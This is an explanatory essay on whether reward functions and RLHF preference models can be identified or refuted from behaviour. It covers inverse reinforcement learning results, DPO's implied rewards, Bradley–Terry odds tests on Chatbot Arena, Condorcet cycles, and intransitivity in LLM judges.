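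The usual model has a list of states, such as the squares of a maze. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine how likely each next state is. The agent receives a reward at each step, and a reward that comes t steps later counts γᵗ as much, where γ is a discount factor below 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

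Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, observed that every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. If the mouse earns nothing whatever it does, running straight to the cheese is no better than walking in circles. The same is true of any constant reward.

Excluding constant rewards doesn't help if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. We can give the mouse a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each state and 0 for anything else, so that it earns the maximum at every step. This is a mathematical version of the psychologist's circular answer about the rat. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed actions much better than the alternatives and rewards few states. Their rule helps us choose between reward functions, but some reward function will still fit whatever the mouse does.

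### A goal and a way of pursuing it

People don't always pursue their goals well, because they forget things, put things off and misjudge their chances. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences if she doesn't know how rational the agent is. They described an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

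Suppose that a man takes his umbrella whenever it rains and leaves it at home whenever it is dry. At least three descriptions of him fit:

| | How he chooses | His rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The action with the highest reward | 1 for taking the umbrella in rain or leaving it in dry weather, 0 otherwise |
| Anti-rational | The action with the lowest reward | −1 for taking the umbrella in rain or leaving it in dry weather, 0 otherwise |
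| Indifferent | These same actions, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

Under the anti-rational description, the man hates staying dry but always does what best keeps him dry. A helpful assistant who accepted this description would hide his umbrella so that he got wet. We can construct the same three descriptions for any policy.

Watching him for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation, and all three descriptions still fit. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is more behaviour to explain, and a man who always acts against his goals might also misreport them.

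This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on his behalf. *Regret* is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that for any policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. For example, suppose an assistant has to order one of two dishes and has no idea which the man prefers. Tossing a coin halves her worst-case expected regret, and she can't do better without some assumption about his tastes.

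### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right answer

The anti-rational man seems absurd, and a scientist might reject him by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. The argument goes as follows:

1. If we have a program for any planner and reward function that fit, we can get the policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
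2. We can build each of the three descriptions in the table from the policy with a few extra instructions. For the indifferent man, the instruction is to ignore the rewards and follow the policy. All three are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Take the pair that we consider correct, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair fits equally well and is hardly any longer.

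The length of a program that generates the man's behaviour depends on how compactly it describes what he does, and very little on which part of it we call his reward. The shortest description may well be that he likes to stay dry and plans sensibly. But the program for the indifferent man can use the same description to generate his behaviour, and add that he doesn't want any of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe correctly what those people want, we have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about such judgements,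 and the same person may change her mind about them. The argument for this conjecture is informal, but even without it, simplicity doesn't favour the correct pair over its reverse.

The result depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language, a short program can perform steps like reversing a sign.

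People often agree about what somebody else wants, even though different goals could explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about goals and rationality that we didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. For example, economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that people choose rationally. This is often a good approximation, but someone who fails to achieve a goal within her reach did not necessarily want to fail.

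### Every language model is optimal for some reward

The objective that developers use in RLHF has the same feature. They don't train a language model only to maximise the reward model's scores, because it could drift away from the kind of text on which those scores are accurate. They also penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. Write π for the probability that the trained model gives to a response, π_ref for the probability under the reference policy, and β for the weight of the penalty. For each prompt, the training tries to maximise

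average of r − β · average of ln(π/π_ref)

where r is the reward and both averages are over the responses that the trained model writes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

π = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z

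The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. We can choose any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy, and use the formula to find a reward function for which the chosen policy is optimal.

Suppose that there are three possible responses and β is 0.1:

| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | ln(π/π_ref) | Reward |
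|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | −0.092 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.092 |

With these rewards, the trained policy receives 0.027 on average, and subtracting its penalty of 0.027 leaves a total of 0. The reference policy has no penalty but receives −0.027. A model that always wrote C would receive 0.092, but its penalty would be 0.161. No policy has a total above 0, so the trained policy is optimal.

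We calculated these rewards without knowing anything about the responses. Response C could be an insult and would still have the highest reward. Saying that the model often writes C because C has a high reward therefore explains nothing if we calculated the reward from the model's own probabilities. We also can't work out how large the rewards are from the policy unless we know β. With β = 1, the same policy would imply rewards ten times as large.

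Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to develop a training method called *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model. They put the formula for r into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusted the language model until the rewards it implied fit the raters' choices. The term with Z cancels because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the method the same way.

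DPO has testable content because the raters' choices restrict the implied rewards. In the example, C's reward is 0.183 higher than A's, so raters should prefer C to A about 54.6 per cent of the time. If they prefer A nine times out of ten, the trained policy isn't optimal for the reward that supposedly explains their choices.

Rafailov and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the reward independently. They trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using preferences generated by a program that classifies text as positive or negative. They could then score the results with the same program. DPO earned more reward at a given distance from the reference policy than the standard reinforcement learning method did. The comparison could have gone the other way, because the program had fixed the reward before any training.

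### Fixing how the agent plans

Behaviour can count against a reward function once we specify how the agent turns rewards into actions. Assuming that the agent acts optimally is a poor choice, because a reward function that is zero everywhere would then fit any behaviour. Researchers often assume instead that the agent usually takes good actions, and takes other actions less often the worse they are.

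*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a version of this in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. If the reward is constant, only the bonus affects the agent's choices, so it takes every action equally often. In this version, zero reward can't explain a rat that turns right 90 per cent of the time.

But some other reward function can. Cao and colleagues proved that if a policy gives every action a positive probability, we can choose any number v(s) as the value of each state s, and there is exactly one reward function that produces both the policy and these values:

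r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

The first term is the DPO formula without the reference policy. The other terms are there because an action can be attractive for what it brings now or for where it leads. A woman who walks through the park every morning may enjoy the park or may want to get to the bakery on the other side. In a single environment, an observer can shift reward between the park and the bakery without changing the policy.

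Fixing the planner therefore rules out most reward functions for a given policy. It doesn't rule out any policy of this kind, so the general claim that the agent is maximising some reward still can't be refuted.

### Observing several environments

We could find out what the woman wants by seeing where she walks when the bakery is closed. Amin and Singh give a similar example with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also slightly rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't make the trip longer. Moving the walls can show whether y is rewarding at all. If the agent goes to y in a maze where y is 4 steps away and x is 11, the experimenter also learns something about how much more x is worth.

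Experiments can't remove every ambiguity, because adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh compare this to whether we count rewards in dollars or cents. They showed that an experimenter who could arrange any environment could find out everything else about a reward function that isn't constant. She would first give the agent choices between pairs of states until she knew the best and the worst. For every other state, she would let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If a mouse stays when the gamble has a 60 per cent chance of the best state, but gambles when the chance is 70 per cent, then staying is worth between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from worst to best. Each further test can halve this range.

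Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even in their best attempt to infer the rewards from a single maze, the largest error averaged more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible gave better estimates.

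Observing the agent in several environments also lets us refute the claim that it has one stable reward function. Cao and colleagues proved that for their kind of agent, two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant, and so do two different discount factors. If there are three actions in each state, the reward function consists of three numbers per state. A policy in one environment gives only two independent probabilities per state, since the three have to add up to 1, but policies in two environments give four. Three numbers can't be adjusted to fit every possible set of four, so there are pairs of policies that no single reward function explains. The two weeks with different prices tested the shopper's preferences in the same way, and as with her, we have to assume that what the agent wants hasn't changed.

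Any reward function that fits the woman's usual walk is enough to imitate it. But as with the prisoners who kept quiet for different reasons, we need to know her motive to predict what she will do when the situation changes.

We can't work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour if we don't know how the agent plans. For example, a mouse that hates cheese and always does the worst it can for itself would behave the same, in every maze we could build, as an ordinary mouse that likes cheese and does the best it can.

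### Limiting what can count as a reward

A third way to make these theories testable is to restrict the reward function. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step, not on what the agent did earlier. Abel and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

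Some of the failures are trivial. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. They earn the same reward under any reward function, so no reward function can make one better than the other.

A more interesting case is a robot that goes through corridors 1 and 2 in turn. Its owner doesn't mind whether it keeps to the left or the right, provided that it does the same in both corridors. Let L₁ and R₁ be the total discounted rewards it gets in corridor 1 for keeping left and right, and L₂ and R₂ the same for corridor 2. Then:

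- Always keeping left earns L₁ + L₂, and always keeping right earns R₁ + R₂.
- The two mixed policies earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂.

The two acceptable policies, always left and always right, together earn L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two mixed policies. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies better than both mixed ones. If always left and always right are both optimal, the mixed policies are optimal too.

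If we only ever see the robot keep left, a Markov reward explains this. But if it keeps left on some days and right on others, no Markov reward explains why it never mixes the two.

The owner can solve her problem by letting the reward depend on the previous corridor and giving the robot a reward of 1 whenever it keeps to the same side as before. This is sensible, but each such change lets rewards explain more behaviour. If the reward can depend in any way on everything the agent has done, we can again reward it for doing whatever it did. Using several rewards at once has a similar effect. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of policies that don't involve chance, including the robot's two acceptable ones, can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards.

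### What different kinds of data leave undetermined

Researchers can infer rewards from comparisons as well as from actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function would make no difference to each kind of data, even if there were an unlimited amount of it:

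| Data | Changes that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and any change to steps the agent can never reach |
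| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length | Changes to steps that are impossible |
| Error-free comparisons of such stretches | Changes to impossible steps, changes of scale, and in some environments other changes that keep the rewards in the same order |

*Shaping* means giving the agent a bonus for entering a state and taking it back when the agent leaves. The amounts are adjusted for discounting so that they cancel, which leaves the agent with no new reason to enter the state.

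The table shows that we can learn more from comparisons with errors than from comparisons without any. If a rater always prefers A to B and B to C, we know the order of the three but not the distances between them. If she picks B over A one time in three and C over B only one time in a hundred, B must be much closer to A than to C. But this inference requires knowing exactly how the frequency of errors depends on the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues assumed the Bradley–Terry form, and many other kinds of error would not reveal the distances.

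An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result when it is used. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the ambiguities in the table are harmless if we only want an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. A doctor who knows only that a patient prefers a full recovery to a partial one, and a partial one to none, can't tell whether to choose a treatment that always gives a partial recovery or one that gives a full recovery half the time and none otherwise.

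The ambiguities can do much more harm in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to state X half the time and state Y half the time, and the true reward is 1 in either case. A learner that infers rewards from a noisily rational agent's actions might conclude that X is worth 101 and Y is worth −99. The average is still 1, so no amount of data from this environment would reveal the mistake. If the action led to X 60 per cent of the time in a new environment, the true average would still be 1, but the learner would expect 21. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, its learned reward can have any average in the new one. This happens because these rewards can depend on the outcome of an action. Comparing short stretches of behaviour would reveal this mistake, since a rater could directly compare reaching X with reaching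 Y.

All these results assume that the learner has the right model of how people act or judge. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture fully how people's behaviour depends on their preferences, and they analyse what happens when the model is wrong. The model may be wrong about discounting, for example, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that don't discount exponentially. A person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If we model this person with a fixed discount factor γ for each day and rewards proportional to the money, the first choice requires γ to be below 0.909 and the second requires it to be above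 0.909. An observer who sees both choices can reject this model, but can't tell from them alone whether the discounting was wrong or whether an extra dollar is worth more to this person next month than it is today.

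## Could any data refute a reward model trained on preferences?

Most reward models in RLHF rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If r is a response's score, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A's score is 1 higher, it is 73 per cent. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the formula to Zermelo in 1929 and its rediscovery to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Elo ratings in chess are also based on it.

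Developers train the reward model to minimise a quantity called the loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(chosen response beats rejected response)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. A network that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every comparison.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If we add 5 to the score of every response to a prompt, all the probabilities stay the same, and this is still true if we add a different constant for each prompt. So if a poem scores 7 and an answer to a tax question scores 2, this doesn't show that raters think more highly of the poem.

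### What Bradley–Terry rules out

Under the formula, the odds that A beats B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). The odds that A beats C must therefore equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often. Both odds are 7 to 3, so the odds that A beats C must be 49 to 9, which means raters should prefer A to C about 84.5 per cent of the time. If they prefer A to C only 75 per cent of the time, no scores fit all three rates.

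With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own rate. There are only n − 1 free scores, because we can set one to zero. The difference, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, is the number of restrictions the model places on the rates. Two responses give no restrictions, three give one, and ten give 36.

Breaking the odds rule refutes Bradley–Terry, but some other way of turning scores into choices may still fit. The table shows what different results for A against C would rule out if A beats B and B beats C 70 per cent of the time each:

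| A beats C | Bradley–Terry | Any rule in which the probability rises with the gap in scores | Any score that is higher for the response most raters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 75% | Ruled out | Fits | Fits |
| 60% | Ruled out | Ruled out | Fits |
| 40% | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

In the third row, the gap between A and C has to be larger than the gap between A and B, so A should beat C more than 70 per cent of the time. In the last row, most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a *Condorcet cycle*. No set of scores can represent it, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

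### Data that can't contradict the model

These restrictions apply to rates, so testing them for a single prompt requires many judgements of the same responses. Developers often have just two responses to each prompt and one vote between them. If we could set each response's score independently, such a vote could never count against the model, because we could bring the loss as close to zero as we liked by raising the winner's score.

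Any ranking of responses fits a reward model if we put the scores in the same order and far enough apart, even though one ranking can yield many comparisons. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons per ranking. Those comparisons can't form a cycle, because a rater who places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C.

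SHP-2, a large public dataset of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, excludes cycles less obviously. It treats comment A as preferred to comment B if A was written later but still has the higher score (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury 2026, *LFQA-HP-1M*). If A was written later and scored higher than B, and B was written later and scored higher than C, then A was also written later and scored higher than C. This method therefore could not have recorded cyclic preferences even if the readers had them.

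Other well-known datasets have similar limits:

| Data | What raters do | Could one rater's judgements on one prompt form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rank four to nine responses | No, a ranking has an order |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations | Choose between two responses | No, there is only one pair |
| PRISM | Rate two to four responses on one screen | No, the ratings are numbers |
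| Chatbot Arena | Choose between two responses or call a tie | No, there is only one pair |

A reward model can make wrong predictions because it scores all responses with one network, so training on some prompts affects its scores on others. Developers can test it by setting some comparisons aside before training and checking whether the model predicts which responses people preferred.

Jahan and her colleagues did this with a very simple scorer. They measured nine qualities of each answer, such as coherence and completeness, and fitted a weight for each quality to human choices. This amounts to a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score is the weighted sum of its qualities. It predicted 68 per cent of the human choices in a separate test set, where guessing would have got about half right. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent without any training on this data.

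If the scorer had done no better than guessing, Bradley–Terry would not have been refuted, because the nine qualities might have been the wrong ones. A psychologist can similarly blame a failed reinforcer on a rat that wasn't hungry. The scorer's success is also limited evidence for the model, because predicting the winner doesn't test whether the odds are right. No scorer can predict every choice if raters disagree, and *ELSPR* (2025) cites a set of open-ended comparisons in which raters agreed only 65.7 per cent of the time.

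### Where the odds go wrong

Chatbot Arena allows a better test. On this public website, people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Each prompt gets only one vote, but the site pools votes across prompts and gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. Voters can then compare the same two models thousands of times, and their votes can violate the odds rule.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million of these votes on 129 models. They expected the rule to fail for closely related models, based on an old objection by the economist Gerard Debreu. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ only in a few details, so listeners may largely agree on which is better. Whether they prefer either recording to a different kind of music is a matter of taste. The better recording can therefore beat the other easily, even though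 the two do almost equally well against everything else.

This is what the researchers found. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 votes that weren't ties. From their results against the same other models, it should have won 60.3 per cent. To measure the effect in general, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k:

log-odds that A beats B = k · (r(A) − r(B))

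Bradley–Terry requires the multiplier k to be the same for every pair. With k set to 1 for pairs of unrelated models, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70 per cent into 76 per cent.

The researchers tested two possible defenses of Bradley–Terry, that related models received different prompts and that their quality changed between votes. The multipliers hardly changed when the researchers reweighted the prompts or gave each model a new score every week. Counting ties, however, reduced the multiplier for versions to about 1.2, and in a smaller set of votes from 2025 the effects were in the same direction but less certain.

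So these votes don't follow Bradley–Terry odds with one score per model. But the multiplier only stretches the gap between two scores, so the model with the higher score still wins most of the votes. When the researchers corrected the scores, the leaderboard order barely changed.

This doesn't show that Bradley–Terry fails for reward models, which score a response to a particular prompt. Raters could follow the odds rule on every prompt and still appear to break it when we average over prompts on which the models have different strengths. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at human comparisons of summaries, where both summaries often came from the same language model. The multiplier for those pairs was 1.17, but the effect wasn't clear in the training data alone, and they left the question open.

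### When majorities form a cycle

Raters can disagree in ways that no score represents, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

If we train a Bradley–Terry model on their choices, it minimises the loss by giving all three responses the same score. It then predicts 50 per cent for every pair, although the true rate is 67 per cent. Training finishes normally with a loss of 0.69, so a developer who looked only at the loss would think that the raters chose at random.

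Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. They required only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever of two responses most raters prefer, not that it fit Bradley–Terry odds. If no pair is tied, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without ties or cycles, the majority's choices put the responses in a single order, so we can number them from worst to best and use those numbers as scores. They also showed that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to check triples.

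They then proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version, at least three raters each independently pick a strict ranking of all the responses at random. With three raters and three responses, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 5.6 per cent. With 300 responses, the same raters' rankings cover 100 separate triples, each with the same independent chance of a cycle. The probability that none contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

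Real raters don't rank responses at random, since nearly all of them will put a correct answer above gibberish. Liu and colleagues extended the result to raters who favour some responses. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater chooses the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses second place the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. Cycles still become almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided the weights stay between fixed limits.

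But this result is limited evidence about people in general. If raters rank responses in this way, the probability that a random rater puts A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population that the raters come from has no cycles. The cycles arise because the number of raters is fixed while the number of responses grows. With enough responses, many weights are nearly equal, and a panel of three raters will often reverse the population's preference between two such responses by chance.

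The proof therefore shows that no reward model is likely to match every majority vote of a small panel on a very large set of responses. A single cycle among three bad responses is enough to satisfy the theorem, so the proof doesn't show that most people's preferences are cyclic, or that the cycles involve responses anyone cares about.

### How often judges contradict themselves

A single rater can also produce a cycle, by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. This doesn't refute Bradley–Terry if she chooses only once from each pair, because the model allows for chance. In the earlier example with rates of 70, 70 and 84.5 per cent, a rater who follows the model exactly produces a cycle about 15 per cent of the time. To refute the model, we need repeated choices in which the cycle persists or cycles in one direction are more common than in the other. Bradley–Terry implies that the two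 directions are equally likely, which is another way to state the odds rule.

None of the formats in the table above asks one person to compare the same three responses in separate pairs, so we can't use them to measure how often people contradict themselves in this way. Language models are easier to test, and researchers have measured cycles in several that serve as judges in place of human raters. Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences between long answers violated transitivity 4.7 per cent of the time, Llama-4's 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's 15.3 per cent. They set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible and, in their main evaluation, took the majority of three answers. If they did the same in the transitivity tests, chance probably explains few of the violations.

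Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the responses and on how researchers count violations. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of only 2 per cent for GPT-4o on another dataset. In the same paper, judges that wrote out their reasoning before comparing two responses were more accurate but less transitive. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises the research as finding that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse in weaker judges.

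*ELSPR* describes a method that filters out the comparisons responsible for these cycles before training a model to judge. Models trained on the filtered data were 13.8 per cent less intransitive and agreed with people slightly more often. If the cycles were mistakes, this is a sensible way to improve a judge. But the filter also removes the observations that could have shown that a single score is inadequate, so the remaining comparisons are no longer a fair test of that.

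Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven language models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which person a runaway car should hit. They repeated each comparison many times and varied the wording and the order of the two items. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

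They statistically tested the condition in the third row of the earlier table, that A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Nearly every combination of model and task violated it by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither wording bias nor order bias can fully explain them.

Preferences can violate this condition without forming a cycle, and Debreu's recordings could be an example. If the better recording beats the other 90 per cent of the time but beats a piece of jazz only 55 per cent of the time, and the other recording beats the jazz 52 per cent of the time, the better recording does worse against the jazz than the condition allows. We can still rank all three. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this kind of dependence between items from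 their own explanation, that a language model switches between several orderings.

### Are raters judging something else?

A Bradley–Terry model can also fail because the score measures the wrong thing. In robotics and games, raters often compare short clips of behaviour, and researchers usually assume that the raters' preferences depend on the total reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge a clip's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best behaviour possible from the same start.

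Suppose that a delivery van starts five steps from its destination and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will be indifferent. But the first clip has a regret of 0, since the van is on the best route. The second has a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Using negative regret as the score, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98 per cent chance that a rater prefers the first clip.

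Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people recruited online. They first taught participants the dollar value of everything in a delivery game, including a gain for reaching the destination and an equal loss for hitting a sheep. The participants then compared pairs of clips. After excluding those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

On preferences held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the choice a person made, while the total-reward model gave about 54 per cent. The difference is modest, but it isn't because the regret model was more flexible. The researchers fixed the rewards before anyone compared the clips and fitted only one number for each account, to set the scale, so either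 account could have predicted the choices less well than the other.

More direct evidence against total reward came from pairs with the same difference in total reward, where people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. But Knox and colleagues suspect that training and how a question is asked can influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes, so the result may not hold for raters who have learned a task differently.

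The choice of account affects what a machine learns. Under the total-reward account, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no preference between clips of equal length. But if this changes a van's reward from -1 to 1 per step, the van should drive around forever instead of reaching its destination. If raters judge regret, their preferences reveal the change, because the better clip under one reward function is the worse one under the other.

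For chatbots, the two accounts are often impossible to tell apart. Knox and colleagues show that they make the same predictions when both clips start in the same place, end the task, and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. If it continues, a rater might choose the answer that would lead to a better conversation, and we would need comparisons of whole conversations to test this.

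### Models without a single score

Some researchers avoid the restrictions by giving up the single score. In Google DeepMind's *Nash learning from human feedback*, a network reads two responses together and estimates the probability that raters prefer the first. Developers then train a language model to write responses that raters would prefer to those of a competing model. In the example with three equal groups of raters, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the solution is to give one response every time only if a majority prefers it to each of the others.

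Such a network can represent any preferences, including cycles. If it can estimate each pair's rate independently, it has 45 free numbers for the 45 rates among ten responses, so it places no restrictions on those rates. It will then always fit the comparisons it was trained on at least as well as Bradley–Terry does, since Bradley–Terry is a special case. A better fit to those comparisons is therefore not evidence that raters' preferences are cyclic. For such evidence, the more flexible model has to predict comparisons it hasn't seen.

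On Chatbot Arena, this flexibility hardly helped. Bakshi and colleagues tested a *general preference model*, which gives each language model several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles like those in rock, paper, scissors. Its predictions of new votes were at most about 0.02 per cent better than Bradley–Terry's, and worse for pairings absent from its training data. A correction with only six extra numbers, based on which models were related, did better, though mostly because it predicted ties. Cycles seem to be a small part of what is wrong with the single score on Arena.

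Chawla and colleagues had more success with a more restrictive model. They assumed that a language model has up to five orderings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and uses one of them at random for each choice. They also allowed some choices to be coin tosses. For 50 items, their model has about 250 free parameters, compared with 49 for a single set of scores. But there are 1,225 pairs, so their model still rules out most patterns of choices.

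The researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and tested them on the held-out pairs. In most cases, models with several orderings predicted these pairs at least as well as models with one. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities. Since the extra orderings improved predictions for held-out pairs, the better fit was not only a result of ruling out fewer patterns of preference.

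This doesn't establish that the orderings exist, and Chawla and colleagues note that they have no independent evidence for them. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the method found one ordering that spares children and pregnant women, with a weight of 59 per cent, and another that spares doctors and executives, with a weight of 26 per cent. If the two orderings belong to different groups of people, someone who spares a doctor rather than a child in one dilemma should also tend to spare executives rather than pregnant women in others. An experimenter could check this by giving the same people both kinds of dilemma.

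## Do raters' judgements measure anything beyond themselves?

A reward model could predict raters' choices as well as possible and still give high scores to bad responses. Developers usually call a response better if raters prefer it, and they both train and test the reward model on raters' preferences. The model can fail this test, but passing only shows that it predicts raters' preferences. If confident mistakes often fool raters, a reward model that gives confident mistakes high scores will do better on the test than one that doesn't.

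Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained and tested reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. Ten models that used only the text all scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. When the researchers added each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt, the best model reached 0.84. This improved the prediction of raters' choices, but if length helped, we would still have to find out whether raters liked longer responses because they were more useful or because they looked more thorough.

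### Validity without a perfect standard

Five years after his paper on the law of effect, Meehl helped work out how psychologists can test a measure when they have no perfect standard to compare it with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the term "construct" for a trait such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that evidence supports interpreting its scores as a measure of the construct.

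They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs no further evidence. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate to fail.

If the scores measure anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to their friends and think less clearly under any kind of threat; if they measure ambition, high scorers should differ from others in their career aims. In the example, the scores correlated 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impaired students' thinking, but hardly at all with career aims. Each of these results could have counted against anxiety, but together they favour it.

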